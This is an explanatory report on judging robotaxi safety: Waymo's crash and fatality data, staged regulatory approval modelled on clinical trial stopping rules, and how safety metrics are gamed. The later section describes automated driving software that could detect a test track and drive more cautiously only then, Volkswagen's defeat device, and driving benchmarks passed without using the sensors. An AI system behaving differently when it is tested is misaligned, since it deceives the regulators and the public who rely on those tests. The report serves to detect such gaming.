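Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small to show a statistically significant difference. It includes deaths in the category "serious injury or worse", which contains three crashes. At most three crashes in its data were therefore fatal, unless there were others for which Waymo couldn't obtain a police report.

Scanlon and colleagues put the US death rate at 1.20 per 100 million miles in 2024. That rate counts people who died, while a fleet's record counts its vehicles involved in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, there is one death but two vehicle involvements. In the IIHS data, human drivers had 4,895 such involvements in 222 billion miles on city streets, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about six over 271.3 million miles.

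If none of Waymo's three crashes was fatal, the data would indicate with 95% confidence that its fatal crash rate is at least 50% below the human rate. If all three were fatal, its rate could still be up to 30% above the human rate, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time. Waymo has now driven enough miles for the exact number of fatal crashes to change the conclusion, so it would be useful for Waymo to publish that number next to its benchmark.

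Indirect evidence is more favourable. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These are the company's own simulations, and they include only crashes that human drivers had, so they can't show whether the software would cause new kinds of fatal crashes.

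The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes makes a reduction in deaths likely, but the RAVE checklist (Scanlon et al.) warns against assuming that results at one severity level apply to another, because the causes can differ.

### What other operators publish

Waymo's own researchers reported that, as of December 2025, only Waymo had published enough data for a rigorous analysis of crash rates. Teoh and colleagues found in 2026 that other operators released few or no mileage figures. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles driven.

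A driverless fleet's crash count can't be compared with that of human drivers unless its mileage is known. The IIHS researchers found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would possibly have reported to the police. Cruise's crash rate would have matched that of human drivers if those cars had driven 10 million miles, but would have been twice as high if they had driven 5 million. Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, published a comparison with human ride-hail drivers covering its first million driverless miles, but no public series lets analysts follow its crash rate as they can follow Waymo's.

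Operators also fill in the federal form differently. For a car without a human driver, Waymo enters "none" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only "none" for 2021 to 2024 returns 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Including remote operators raises the total to 576 and reduces Waymo's share to 79%. A study of "driverless vehicles" that selects only "none" could therefore be almost entirely about Waymo, and its readers might not notice.

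The IIHS researchers want the regulator to require operators to report mileage by month and location, keep one record per crash, and grade injuries on the scale that police use. Until then, analysts can compare other operators only by their mix of crashes. Jang found that single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path make up a smaller share of ADS crashes than of human drivers' crashes. These shares don't measure how often a fleet crashes, because a fleet with ten times as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

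## Approving in stages and deciding when to stop

Waymo could show that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers only after it had put them on the road without drivers. An official who required that evidence before allowing any driverless cars would never have got it. Officials can instead allow a little driving, look at the results, and then allow more. The FDA once did something similar with diabetes drugs, setting a looser limit on heart risk before approval than after it. This approach requires deciding in advance which results would justify more driving and which would be reason to stop.

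### London and Danks's proposal

In *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, the philosophers London and Danks (2018) make the fullest case for approving automated vehicles in stages. They start from how regulators test car parts. To test brakes, an engineer fixes the conditions, measures performance, and passes or fails the car. This works only if the engineer knows the conditions in which the part will operate. Cruise control meets this requirement because the driver decides whether the road and traffic suit a steady speed. An ADS has to identify the situation itself and choose behaviour to suit. Nobody can list all those situations beforehand or write a fixed test for them, and London and Danks doubt that a performance standard for recognising situations is possible.

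This is a strong argument against relying on a single test before deployment, but a weaker one against using an injury rate, because the rate covers every situation the fleet met, including any that nobody had listed. London and Danks accept such rates if they apply to a stated setting. They consider a claim like "accident-free for two million miles" fairly uninformative because it leaves out where the car drove.

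They therefore want the regulator to approve an "ensemble", meaning the hardware, the software and the developer's assumptions about where the vehicle will drive. For example, a delivery truck might run between an airport and a few depots on controlled roads. If its owner starts sending it to any address in the city, the ensemble is new and needs new evidence, even though the hardware and software are the same.

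Approval would proceed in phases:

1. In *early-phase testing*, the developer uses simulation and closed tracks to find where the vehicle fails. The truck's developer might discover that a road closure forces it off its route, and would then have to teach it to handle detours or restrict where it may go.
2. *Transitional testing* moves to public roads under close monitoring. It begins in easy conditions and adds difficulty on purpose, because simply driving around and recording what happens may never produce the hard cases.
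3. *Confirmatory testing* measures reliability in ordinary traffic over a longer period. Trained engineers supervise at first and trace the cause of every intervention.
4. *Monitoring* continues after approval, as it does for a prescription drug, and approval covers only the settings in which the vehicle met its benchmarks.

The regulator would need the power to block sales, demand changes to approved vehicles and obtain all the developer's data, with protection for trade secrets.

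Each move to the next phase is still a pass-or-fail decision, although London and Danks present staged approval as an alternative to pass-or-fail tests. Their proposal is about the order in which to apply thresholds, and it leaves the thresholds themselves to the regulator, which would set them through deliberation and public consultation.

### Consent, updates and delay

London and Danks concede that bystanders never agreed to take part in road tests. They argue that some learning on public roads is unavoidable, and that a regulator able to halt testing protects people better than the present system. That power limits the harm, but bystanders still haven't consented. Some emergency medical trials also enrol patients who are unable to consent. According to the FDA's draft guidance *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), these are the only trials for which its regulations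 require an independent committee to monitor the data. By the same reasoning, road tests would also need an independent committee.

A second objection is that a robotaxi's software keeps changing after approval. London and Danks want a fresh evaluation after any change to the ensemble, including a move to new streets. If that meant repeating every phase, even a small safety fix would take months to approve. It would be more workable to match the evaluation to the change, so that a minor fix is tested in simulation and a new set of sensors goes back to supervised driving.

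London and Danks also expect their system to slow development, and they consider the delay justified, as society does with drugs. They give no figures, but a hypothetical case shows when limiting a fleet's mileage reduces injuries. Suppose a regulator caps a fleet at 5 million miles in a year when it could have driven 20 million, and the other 15 million are driven by humans, who have one injury crash per million miles. The cap leads to 12 more injury crashes if the fleet is 80% safer than those drivers, and prevents 30 if the fleet is three times as dangerous. It therefore reduces expected injury crashes only if the chance that the fleet is the dangerous one exceeds 12 in 42, or 29%. That may be a fair guess for a first vehicle from an unknown company, but it is far too high for a fleet with a long, good record on similar streets, so such a fleet should have larger first stages.

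London and Danks also foresee political trouble. The benefits of the regulator they propose would be spread thinly over the public while a few developers bore the costs, and those developers might come to influence the regulator.

### How Waymo approves a release

In the United States, the developer itself makes most of these decisions. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how their employer, Waymo, decides whether a new version may carry passengers. Reviewers apply twelve criteria:

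| Criterion | What the reviewers examine | Basis of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed every hazard in scope and verified the remedies | Process |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible and how damaging an attack would be | Risk rating and process |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its test | Process |
| Collision avoidance testing | Crashes and injuries in conflicts that others start, compared with a model of an attentive driver | Numerical |
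| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers | Numerical |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Numerical |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of violations, plus a reading of selected events | Mostly numerical |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Qualitative, drawing on numbers |
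| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could injure badly, and confidence that few remain undiscovered | Mixed |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with each bug, assuming its worst plausible result | Process |
| Risk management | Whether staff have resolved serious open issues on time | Process |
| Field safety | Whether staff monitor the fleet and can suspend service | Process |

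Process criteria can contain numbers too, such as the share of hazard analyses completed. But that figure measures the engineers' work, and a company could finish every analysis and still have a dangerous car.

Favarò and colleagues do not publish any of the targets. They argue that industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. An outsider can therefore see what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be.

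At Waymo, the specialist responsible for each method reports on the release and proposes targets. A committee of senior managers turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. Waymo sets its targets before each review, as in a trial, but the same board approves both the targets and the release. The board weighs the criteria together, and no formal rule blocks a release for missing a particular one, though single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

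The board also decides how a release may be used. It can exclude dense fog from the ODD, introduce the software to part of the fleet first, cap total mileage, and divide that mileage between cities according to how well the company knows them. A mileage cap limits the damage from a mistake. If a faulty release caused one serious injury per million miles, a cap of 2 million miles would limit the expected number of serious injuries to two. London and Danks would give these controls to a regulator, and Waymo already uses them voluntarily.

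### When a clinical trial stops

Checking a trial's results repeatedly while it is running can raise the chance of a false positive. Researchers usually calculate *Z*, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. If the treatment does nothing, a single check has a 5% chance of producing a *Z* beyond 1.96 in either direction. If researchers check five times at equal intervals and stop as soon as *Z* passes that threshold, the chance rises to about 14%.

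Trials therefore fix stricter boundaries in advance. Dworkin, Evans and colleagues, in *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, describe three common sets, each of which keeps the overall error at about 5%:

| Share of data collected | Haybittle–Peto | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 40% | 3 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 60% | 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
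| 80% | 3 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 100% | 1.99 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

The Pocock boundary makes early success easiest but requires stronger evidence at the final analysis. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary requires extremely strong evidence at first, when a few patients can change the result, and makes the final threshold only slightly stricter than it would be without interim analyses.

*Adaptive designs in randomized clinical trials* reanalyzes a bone marrow cancer trial and shows why early results call for caution. After a third of the expected events, one treatment appeared to cut the rate of progression or death by 27%. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary required a 48% cut to stop the trial, so it would have continued. After two thirds of the events, the apparent benefit had shrunk to 13%.

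Stopping early also has drawbacks even when the treatment works. The FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), a draft of an international guideline, warns that trials tend to stop when the data happen to look extreme, which exaggerates the benefit. Trials that stop early also provide less evidence about side effects and particular groups of patients. Under the draft, stopping early should therefore require both a large effect and strong evidence for it, and often a minimum number of patients.

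A data monitoring committee usually sees the interim results and recommends whether to continue the trial. The company appoints its members, but they should have no stake in the result and no other role in the trial. The company's staff should not see how the groups compare, because knowing this could change how they run the trial.

A data monitoring committee needs less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees*. This makes sense because wrongly continuing a trial injures patients, which is worse than delaying a useful drug by wrongly stopping.

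### Waymo's record as a trial stopped early

In December 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin applied this reasoning to robotaxis in the *New York Times*. *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a post on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, quotes his argument. Researchers end a trial early when a treatment works so well that giving anyone else a placebo would be unethical. Slotkin thought Waymo's results looked that strong, and concluded that there was a "public health imperative" to expand autonomous vehicle use quickly.

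Chance is very unlikely to explain Waymo's low number of serious-injury crashes. Slotkin used data from 96 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 20 crashes with a serious injury or death at the rate in Waymo's later benchmark, and Waymo had at most three. A fleet no safer than human drivers would do that well about once in 480,000 attempts. This corresponds to a *Z* of about 4.6, which passes even the strictest boundary in the table. By June 2026, Waymo had three such crashes against 58 expected, and *Z* was above 9.

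The advantage also hasn't shrunk as the miles have accumulated, unlike the apparent benefit in the cancer trial. Slotkin cited a reduction of more than 90% in the most serious crashes. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) gives a 94% reduction in serious injuries after 220 million miles, and Waymo's latest figure is 95%.

The evidence on deaths, however, would not have led any committee to stop a trial of survival. In an interview published as NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), Slotkin said his article had mentioned two deaths, neither of them Waymo's fault. Human drivers on city streets would have been in about two fatal crashes over 96 million miles, regardless of fault. If both deaths are in his data, the data show no reduction in fatal crashes.

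*Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles*, analyst Michael Barnard's reply to Slotkin in CleanTechnica, makes the same point about deaths and warns against reading too much into small numbers. That warning applies much more to deaths than to serious injuries, where the difference is too large to be due to chance.

Comparability is a more serious problem, because Waymo has no randomised control group, only a benchmark that its own staff estimated. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quotes a defender of the figures who agreed that an outside analysis would be more credible, but noted that nobody else had done one. The IIHS has since analysed less severe crashes and found a similar result.

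Waymo had three serious crashes, while human drivers would have had an estimated 58. Waymo would still pass the Haybittle–Peto boundary of 3 if the true human number were 13, so the benchmark would have to be more than four times too high to change the result. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark for all injuries is 3.6 times the IIHS figure, so an almost fourfold error is conceivable in one city, but hardly in all cities at once.

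Slotkin also picked his time point after seeing the data, whereas a trial has to plan its interim checks in advance. Scanlon and colleagues recommend that developers publish benchmarks beforehand and justify the period they report on. Doing so would largely answer this objection, which makes little practical difference here because the result is so far past the boundary.

Slotkin's argument is weakest where it moves from these results to rapid expansion. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* notes that his data came from four warm, dry cities. The cars had also done little freeway driving, and Gizmodo's *Maybe We Should Pump the Brakes* reports that Waymo received permission for Bay Area freeways only in November 2025. Just as a trial that stops early in adults doesn't show that the drug is safe for infants, 96 million miles on dry city streets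 are little evidence of how the cars would handle black ice or a stalled truck at 65 miles an hour. Barnard recommends controlled expansion for this reason. The evidence does justify more cars on the kinds of street where Waymo already drives.

### Would a drug trial with such deaths be halted?

Schneier sets Slotkin's article beside the opposite argument, from a writer of *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*. Automated vehicles have killed and injured people around the world, the writer says, and a drug trial with so many deaths would surely have been halted. A drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would die of cancer anyway.

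As several of Schneier's readers replied, drug companies do compare deaths with a drug to deaths without it. Patients die in most cancer trials, and the committee checks whether more die on the drug. The CAST investigators stopped their heart rhythm trial because of that comparison.

A raw count of deaths can also include crashes that the automated vehicle did nothing to cause. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes an empty Waymo waiting at a red light in San Francisco in January 2025. A Tesla driver going 98 miles an hour hit the line of stopped cars, pushing one into the Waymo and killing someone in the car that was pushed. According to Miller, that crash makes up a third of a statistical case that Waymos are more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers.

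The FDA distinguishes harms that patients would often suffer anyway, such as heart attacks in older people, from rare reactions that a single case can reasonably link to the drug. Detecting the first kind requires comparing groups, but one case of the second may be enough to signal a problem. A rear-end collision at a red light is like the heart attacks, whereas the Cruise robotaxi's dragging of a pedestrian in 2023 is like the rare reaction. After a case like that, a regulator shouldn't wait for a second before halting the fleet, however good the fleet's average safety record is.

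### A staged plan for one city

The following plan is an invented example for a company that wants to bring robotaxis to a new city. The reference driver has one injury crash per million miles on the city's streets and one per 2 million on its freeways. The endpoint is any crash that involves one of the company's vehicles and injures someone, regardless of fault.

| Stage | Endpoint | Reference driver | Expand if at most | Pause by the end of the stage at |
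|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 1 million miles with a safety driver | Injury crashes, including those that simulation predicts without the driver's takeovers | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2. 5 million driverless miles, by day, on slower streets | Injury crashes | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 3. 20 million driverless miles, all streets except freeways, at all hours | Injury crashes | 20 | 12 | 29 |
| 4. 10 million driverless freeway miles | Injury crashes on freeways | 5 | 2 | 10 |

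The first stage only screens out very bad vehicles. A vehicle with five times the reference driver's crash rate would pass 4% of the time. The second stage allows some uncertainty, since with two crashes, the 95% upper limit on the fleet's crash rate is still about 26% above the reference driver's. The third requires evidence that the fleet is safer than the reference driver. A fleet 80% safer would pass all three stages about 90% of the time. A fleet exactly as safe as the reference driver would pass the third only 4% of the time, so a regulator content with equal safety should choose a looser limit.

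The regulator recalculates the reference rate for the roads that each stage adds. City miles don't count towards the freeway stage, and a first winter with snow would need its own stage.

Slotkin's idea fits in the third stage as a single planned check after 10 million miles. If the fleet has had at most one injury crash by then, compared with the ten expected for the reference driver, it can expand immediately. A fleet no safer than the reference driver would pass this check about once in 2,000 attempts.

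The rule for pausing is deliberately easier to trigger. At each check, the regulator pauses the fleet if a fleet as safe as the reference driver would have at least that many crashes less than 5% of the time. In the second stage, the regulator checks every million miles, and the limits at successive checks are 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10 total crashes. The chance of mistakenly pausing an acceptable fleet during the stage is at most 12%. A fleet three times as dangerous as the reference driver would have at least a 79% chance of being paused within 3 million miles. By then, it would have had about nine injury crashes, compared with three for the reference driver. Testing on public roads carries this risk, which is why the early stages should be small.

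An Australian trial of rehabilitation services, which introduced the treatment at one site after another, used a stricter rule for stopping. According to *Statistical analysis plan for the stepped wedge clinical trial Healing Right Way*, its committee could recommend stopping if serious adverse events exceeded those under the old care by three standard errors. Applying that rule to the second stage here would mean waiting for about 12 crashes.

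A fleet whose count falls between the two limits stays at its current stage. It may repeat that stage once, after the company has published the first result. Allowing one repeat raises the second-stage pass rate for a fleet no better than the reference driver from 12% to 23%, so unlimited attempts would make the threshold meaningless.

Some events should lead to a pause without any statistics:

- a car drives on after hitting a person, or moves while someone is underneath it
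- cars repeatedly pass stopped school buses, as Waymo's did in 2025 before a recall to update the software
- a car blocks an ambulance or fire engine and nobody can move it promptly.

Slotkin responded to the school bus reports by saying that people commit the same offence hundreds of thousands of times a year, and that an update can quickly fix the self-driving cars. But until the update arrives, every car with that software may make the same mistake, which is a good reason to pause the fleet or keep it off streets near schools.

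The regulator should appoint a panel from outside the company to do the checking, since many of the people at risk never agreed to take part. The panel needs each month's crashes and miles, broken down by road type, hour of day and software version. Annual reviews, such as those British law requires, would be too slow on their own. At 5 million miles a year, the fleet three times as dangerous as the reference driver would have about 15 injury crashes before the first review.

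After a pause, the company has to identify the cause, show that it has fixed the problem, and restart one stage lower. The regulator withdraws permission if the fleet reaches a pause limit again after the fix, or if the company withholds crash or mileage data. The regulator can withdraw permission for only part of the service, so cars with a fault that appears only at freeway speed may still be allowed on city streets.

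## How endpoints are gamed and how to detect it

Once permission to drive depends on a crash count, a company has a reason to lower the count, and it may find ways to do so without making its cars safer. In 1975, when central banks were trying to control the economy through the money supply, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. This became Goodhart's law, which is better known in a later wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

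A developer can improve a safety figure without improving safety by leaving things out of its reports, changing which events count, driving where events are rare, or fitting the vehicle to the test. Some do this on purpose. Others work honestly on the number they were given, and the number drifts away from safety without anyone noticing. The figure misleads just as much either way, and mostly the same checks expose it, so intent matters more to a prosecutor than to an assessor. (A surrogate can also fail when nobody has gamed anything, as the heart rhythm drugs in CAST did.)

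### What Cruise left out of its reports

On 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian after a hit-and-run driver had thrown her into its path. The next morning, Cruise staff described the crash in a video call with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, they didn't mention the dragging. They tried to play a video that showed it, but technical problems kept that part from playing. Cruise gave NHTSA a copy of the video the same day, but left the dragging out of its written report of 3 October and its follow-up on 11 October. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise first described the dragging in a written report on 3 November.

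Cruise paid three penalties. Claims Journal (2024) reported that California's utilities regulator fined it the maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty in September 2024. In November, Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors can revive the charge if it breaks the agreement within three years. Losing its driverless permit, which it never regained, probably cost Cruise far more than these fines. General Motors later stopped funding the robotaxi service.

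Accounts of Cruise's intent conflict. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that a law firm investigating for the company found that staff had not deliberately misled regulators. The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude. Later that year, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation.

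The omission would not have changed Cruise's injury rate, but it hid the part of the crash that pointed to a dangerous fault in the car, not just another driver's mistake. NHTSA discovered the omission by watching video it had requested. A regulator that relied on written reports would have learned of it a month later. Cruise later added details to four other reports, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

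### California's disengagement reports

Until April 2026, companies testing automated vehicles in California had to report their mileage and number of disengagements each year. A disengagement meant switching off autonomous mode because the technology had failed or a person needed to take over for safety.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) described these reports as records of each company's own testing, not as a comparison between companies. Companies and journalists used them to compare companies anyway. Waymo (2019) announced that it had halved its rate in 2018, to one disengagement every 11,017 miles.

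A company can lower its disengagement rate by improving its software or by having its safety drivers wait longer before intervening. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) cites simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five of the manual disengagements they reported would have ended in a collision without the driver. Suppose drivers take over 100 times in a million miles and prevent 20 collisions. If the company tells them to wait longer and they take over only 50 times in the same distance, the rate halves, even if they act too late in two of the 20 dangerous cases and the fleet has two more collisions.

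Companies also had some freedom in deciding what to count. MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019) gives the figures for Apple's test cars. From April 2017 to June 2018, Apple counted 76,557 disengagements in 24,604 miles, or about three per mile. (The article's own figure of one every 1.1 miles seems to include later miles.) In July 2018 Apple began to report only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a crash or a traffic violation. It then reported 28 in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. The rate fell more than 6,000-fold, far more than better software could explain over one summer.

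Apple explained the change openly, and its new definition was arguably closer to safety than the old one. But anyone who compared Apple's later rate with a rival's full count would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Some companies' records were also incomplete. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) compared the 2015 to 2019 disengagement reports with the same companies' crash reports and found disengagements before crashes that were missing from the disengagement reports.

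The DMV abolished the reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", as it explains in California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists what companies must report instead, in addition to crashes:

- total miles driven
- every time a driverless car gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it
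- every time a test driver takes over because of a system failure
- during testing, hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour.

Braking counts as hard if the car slows by at least 3 m/s and decelerates at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second. An auditor can check this from the car's logs, but engineers could set the software to brake at 4.9 m/s² to avoid the count. The company has more discretion over what counts as a "system failure". If the software misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver intervenes, the company must report the event if it calls it a malfunction, but not if it calls it a precaution. The system-failure measure came from stakeholders who wanted to avoid reporting routine takeovers.

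### Easy miles in the denominator

A company can also lower its crash rate by adding low-risk miles. Suppose human drivers have 3 injury crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.3 on motorways, while a fleet has 4 and 0.4, a third more on each. If the fleet drives 5 million miles on city streets and 15 million on motorways, it has 26 injury crashes in 20 million miles, or 1.3 per million. That is 57% below the human rate on city streets. But weighting the human rates by the fleet's mix of roads gives the right benchmark, 0.975 per million, and the fleet's rate is a third higher than that.

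California's disengagement data made this hard to detect because they didn't record which types of road the cars had used, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes. Mileage quotas have the same weakness. Under the state's new rules, a heavy truck needs 500,000 test miles with a safety driver before it may drive without one, and only 100,000 of them have to be in California. Completing those miles shows little unless the regulator also checks how difficult the roads were.

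Time spent standing still can inflate a score, just as distance driven in easy conditions can. Bench2Drive, a widely used test of driving software in simulation, scores passenger comfort as the share of one-second segments in which acceleration, jolting and turning stay within set limits, which a stationary car always meets. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the comfort scores of eight models rose with the time they spent standing still, with a correlation of 0.97. Programming errors made this worse by exaggerating the jolts in moving cars. When the researchers corrected the errors and scored comfort per metre driven, the correlation fell to 0.06. The paper does not suggest that any developer exploited the flaw.

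Correcting for exposure can also favour the company that does it. In October 2024 Waymo began weighting its human benchmark by where its own cars drive, which raised the benchmark for injury crashes from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. The correction is sound, but Waymo's crash rate looks better against the higher benchmark. Waymo (2025) publishes its mileage and the human crash data for areas of about half a square mile, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

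### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product deliberately designed to game a test. Laboratories measured emissions by running a car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Software in the cars detected signs of the test, such as wheels turning while the steering wheel stayed still, and switched the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the software reduced those controls, and some models emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by fitting measuring equipment to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In 2015 the company admitted that about 11 million cars had the software.

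An automated vehicle has to identify its surroundings anyway, so a dishonest developer could program it to drive more cautiously whenever its cameras detect a test track or a standard crash dummy. Honest engineers could end up with nearly the same result if they keep adjusting the software until it passes a published list of scenarios, because it may then handle those scenarios well and others badly.

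### High scores without seeing the road

Researchers developing driving software had this kind of problem for several years. Many tested their models on nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recorded scenes from Boston and Singapore with about 40,000 annotated moments. At each moment, the model predicts the car's path over the next three seconds. The main score is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took, and a second score is the share of predicted paths that hit another road user. Researchers call this an open-loop test because the car never follows the model's path, so the model's mistakes don't affect the situations it faces next.

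Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, built a small neural network that received no camera or lidar data, and called it an "impractical toy". Its input was 21 numbers describing the car's recent path, speed and acceleration and whether it was to turn left, turn right or go straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a leading model that used cameras, and 1.03 for UniAD, another well-known model. VAD had a lower collision rate, 0.14% against 0.19%, but this difference came from two or three of the 4,819 test samples.

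Part of the model's success came from being told whether to turn or go straight. The researchers followed common practice and derived this instruction from what the human driver did next. If the car moved more than two metres to the left within three seconds, the instruction was "turn left". The model, like others, was therefore given a small part of the answer. Without the instruction, its error was 0.35 metres.

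Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, repeated the experiment without the car's recent path, because a human driver had produced it. They also gave UniAD the same information about the car's motion that VAD already had, and added a measure of how often a predicted path crossed the edge of the road:

| Model | Average error | Collisions | Crosses the road edge |
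|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, with cameras | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD, with cameras | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Small network, without cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Going straight on at the same speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

The network without cameras had the lowest error, but it crossed the road edge almost twice as often as UniAD. The new measure reverses the order of the first three models.

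The main reason for these results is that nuScenes consists mostly of easy driving. The car goes straight in 73.9% of the data, and its speed and direction are usually enough to predict where it will be three seconds later. Models that also had cameras learned to rely on speed and direction too. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, it could no longer detect anything around the car, but its planned paths barely changed. When they set the input speed to 100 metres per second, it planned wildly impractical paths.

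The collision score was also too crude to distinguish between good models. It divided the scene into half-metre squares, and Zhai and colleagues found that this marked about 2% of the human drivers' real paths as collisions, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

Nothing suggests that the developers of these models meant to cheat. Information about a car's own motion is useful for driving, and adding it reduced the error that everyone was trying to reduce. But, as Goodhart described, a lower error was no longer evidence of better driving.

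### How driving tests had changed by 2026

NAVSIM, a newer test based on real recordings, removes the easiest scenes. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), it selects those in which the car's future path can't simply be extrapolated from its past. It also replaces the distance from the human driver's path with a score for the quality of the planned path:

*score = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12*

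Each term ranges from 0 to 1. Causing a collision or leaving the road can reduce the whole score to zero. A model also can't score well merely by driving timidly. A car that stays still on a clear road gets full marks for everything except progress, and scores 7/12, or 58%.

Researchers also run more closed-loop tests, in which a simulated car carries out the model's decisions and other road users react. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results from open-loop and closed-loop tests. Across seven models, the old distance error did not correlate significantly with the closed-loop driving score. UniAD had the lowest error but the second-worst driving score. Across eight models, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score on Bench2Drive.

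The comparison covers only eight models, and some ranked differently on the two benchmarks. SafeDrive had the best scores for avoiding collisions and ranked third on NAVSIM, but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful, because they also say that the version of Bench2Drive they used for this comparison scores speed separately.

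Closed-loop tests also have flaws. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often replaced a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, in some scenarios more than half the time. When they disabled this on a set of ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53 to 20, while VAD's stayed at 52. A car that ignored its sensors, drove at a constant 5 metres per second and steered towards the next point scored 49, within five points of both models under the standard controller. The nuScenes findings three years earlier had also shown a blind car coming close to well-known models, and researchers had adopted Bench2Drive partly because that older test was too easy to pass.

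*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends at least one test on real recordings and one in which other road users react. Using both makes it harder for a model to score well because of one test's weaknesses. Developers can still tune a model to the NAVSIM benchmark, because its first version has no standard set of scenes for choosing between versions of a model. *S2Planner* (2026) sets aside part of the training data for this purpose and recommends publishing which scenes it contains. If a team instead tries 20 versions on the final test and reports the best one, it has chosen that version partly because it was lucky on those scenes.

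### Outcome switching and Waymo's safety page

In medical research, outcome switching means changing a trial's primary outcome after seeing the results. Suppose a drug does nothing and a trial measures ten independent outcomes. The chance that at least one looks statistically significant at the usual 5% level is about 40%. If the researchers present that outcome as the one they had planned to test, readers will mistake a chance result for a real effect. Public trial registers let readers compare the original plan with the published paper.

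In June 2025 Waymo added crashes with a serious injury or worse to its safety page and removed the comparison for all police-reported crashes. It kept the outcomes for crashes with an airbag deployment and crashes with any reported injury. Waymo said the three outcomes now shown measure safety directly and had been the main focus of its latest paper. It also said that police in California under-record crashes that only damage property, which makes the state hard to compare with other places. The police-reported results are still available as a public download.

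This resembles outcome switching because Waymo chose the outcomes after seeing the data. The change also probably made its page more flattering, since the IIHS study found a larger advantage over human drivers in injury crashes than in all reportable crashes. However, trial teams that switch outcomes usually hide the original one, whereas Waymo announced the change, explained it and kept publishing the old comparison. It also moved towards the outcomes that matter most. Its point about California is fair, although it could have kept the comparison on the page for cities in other states.

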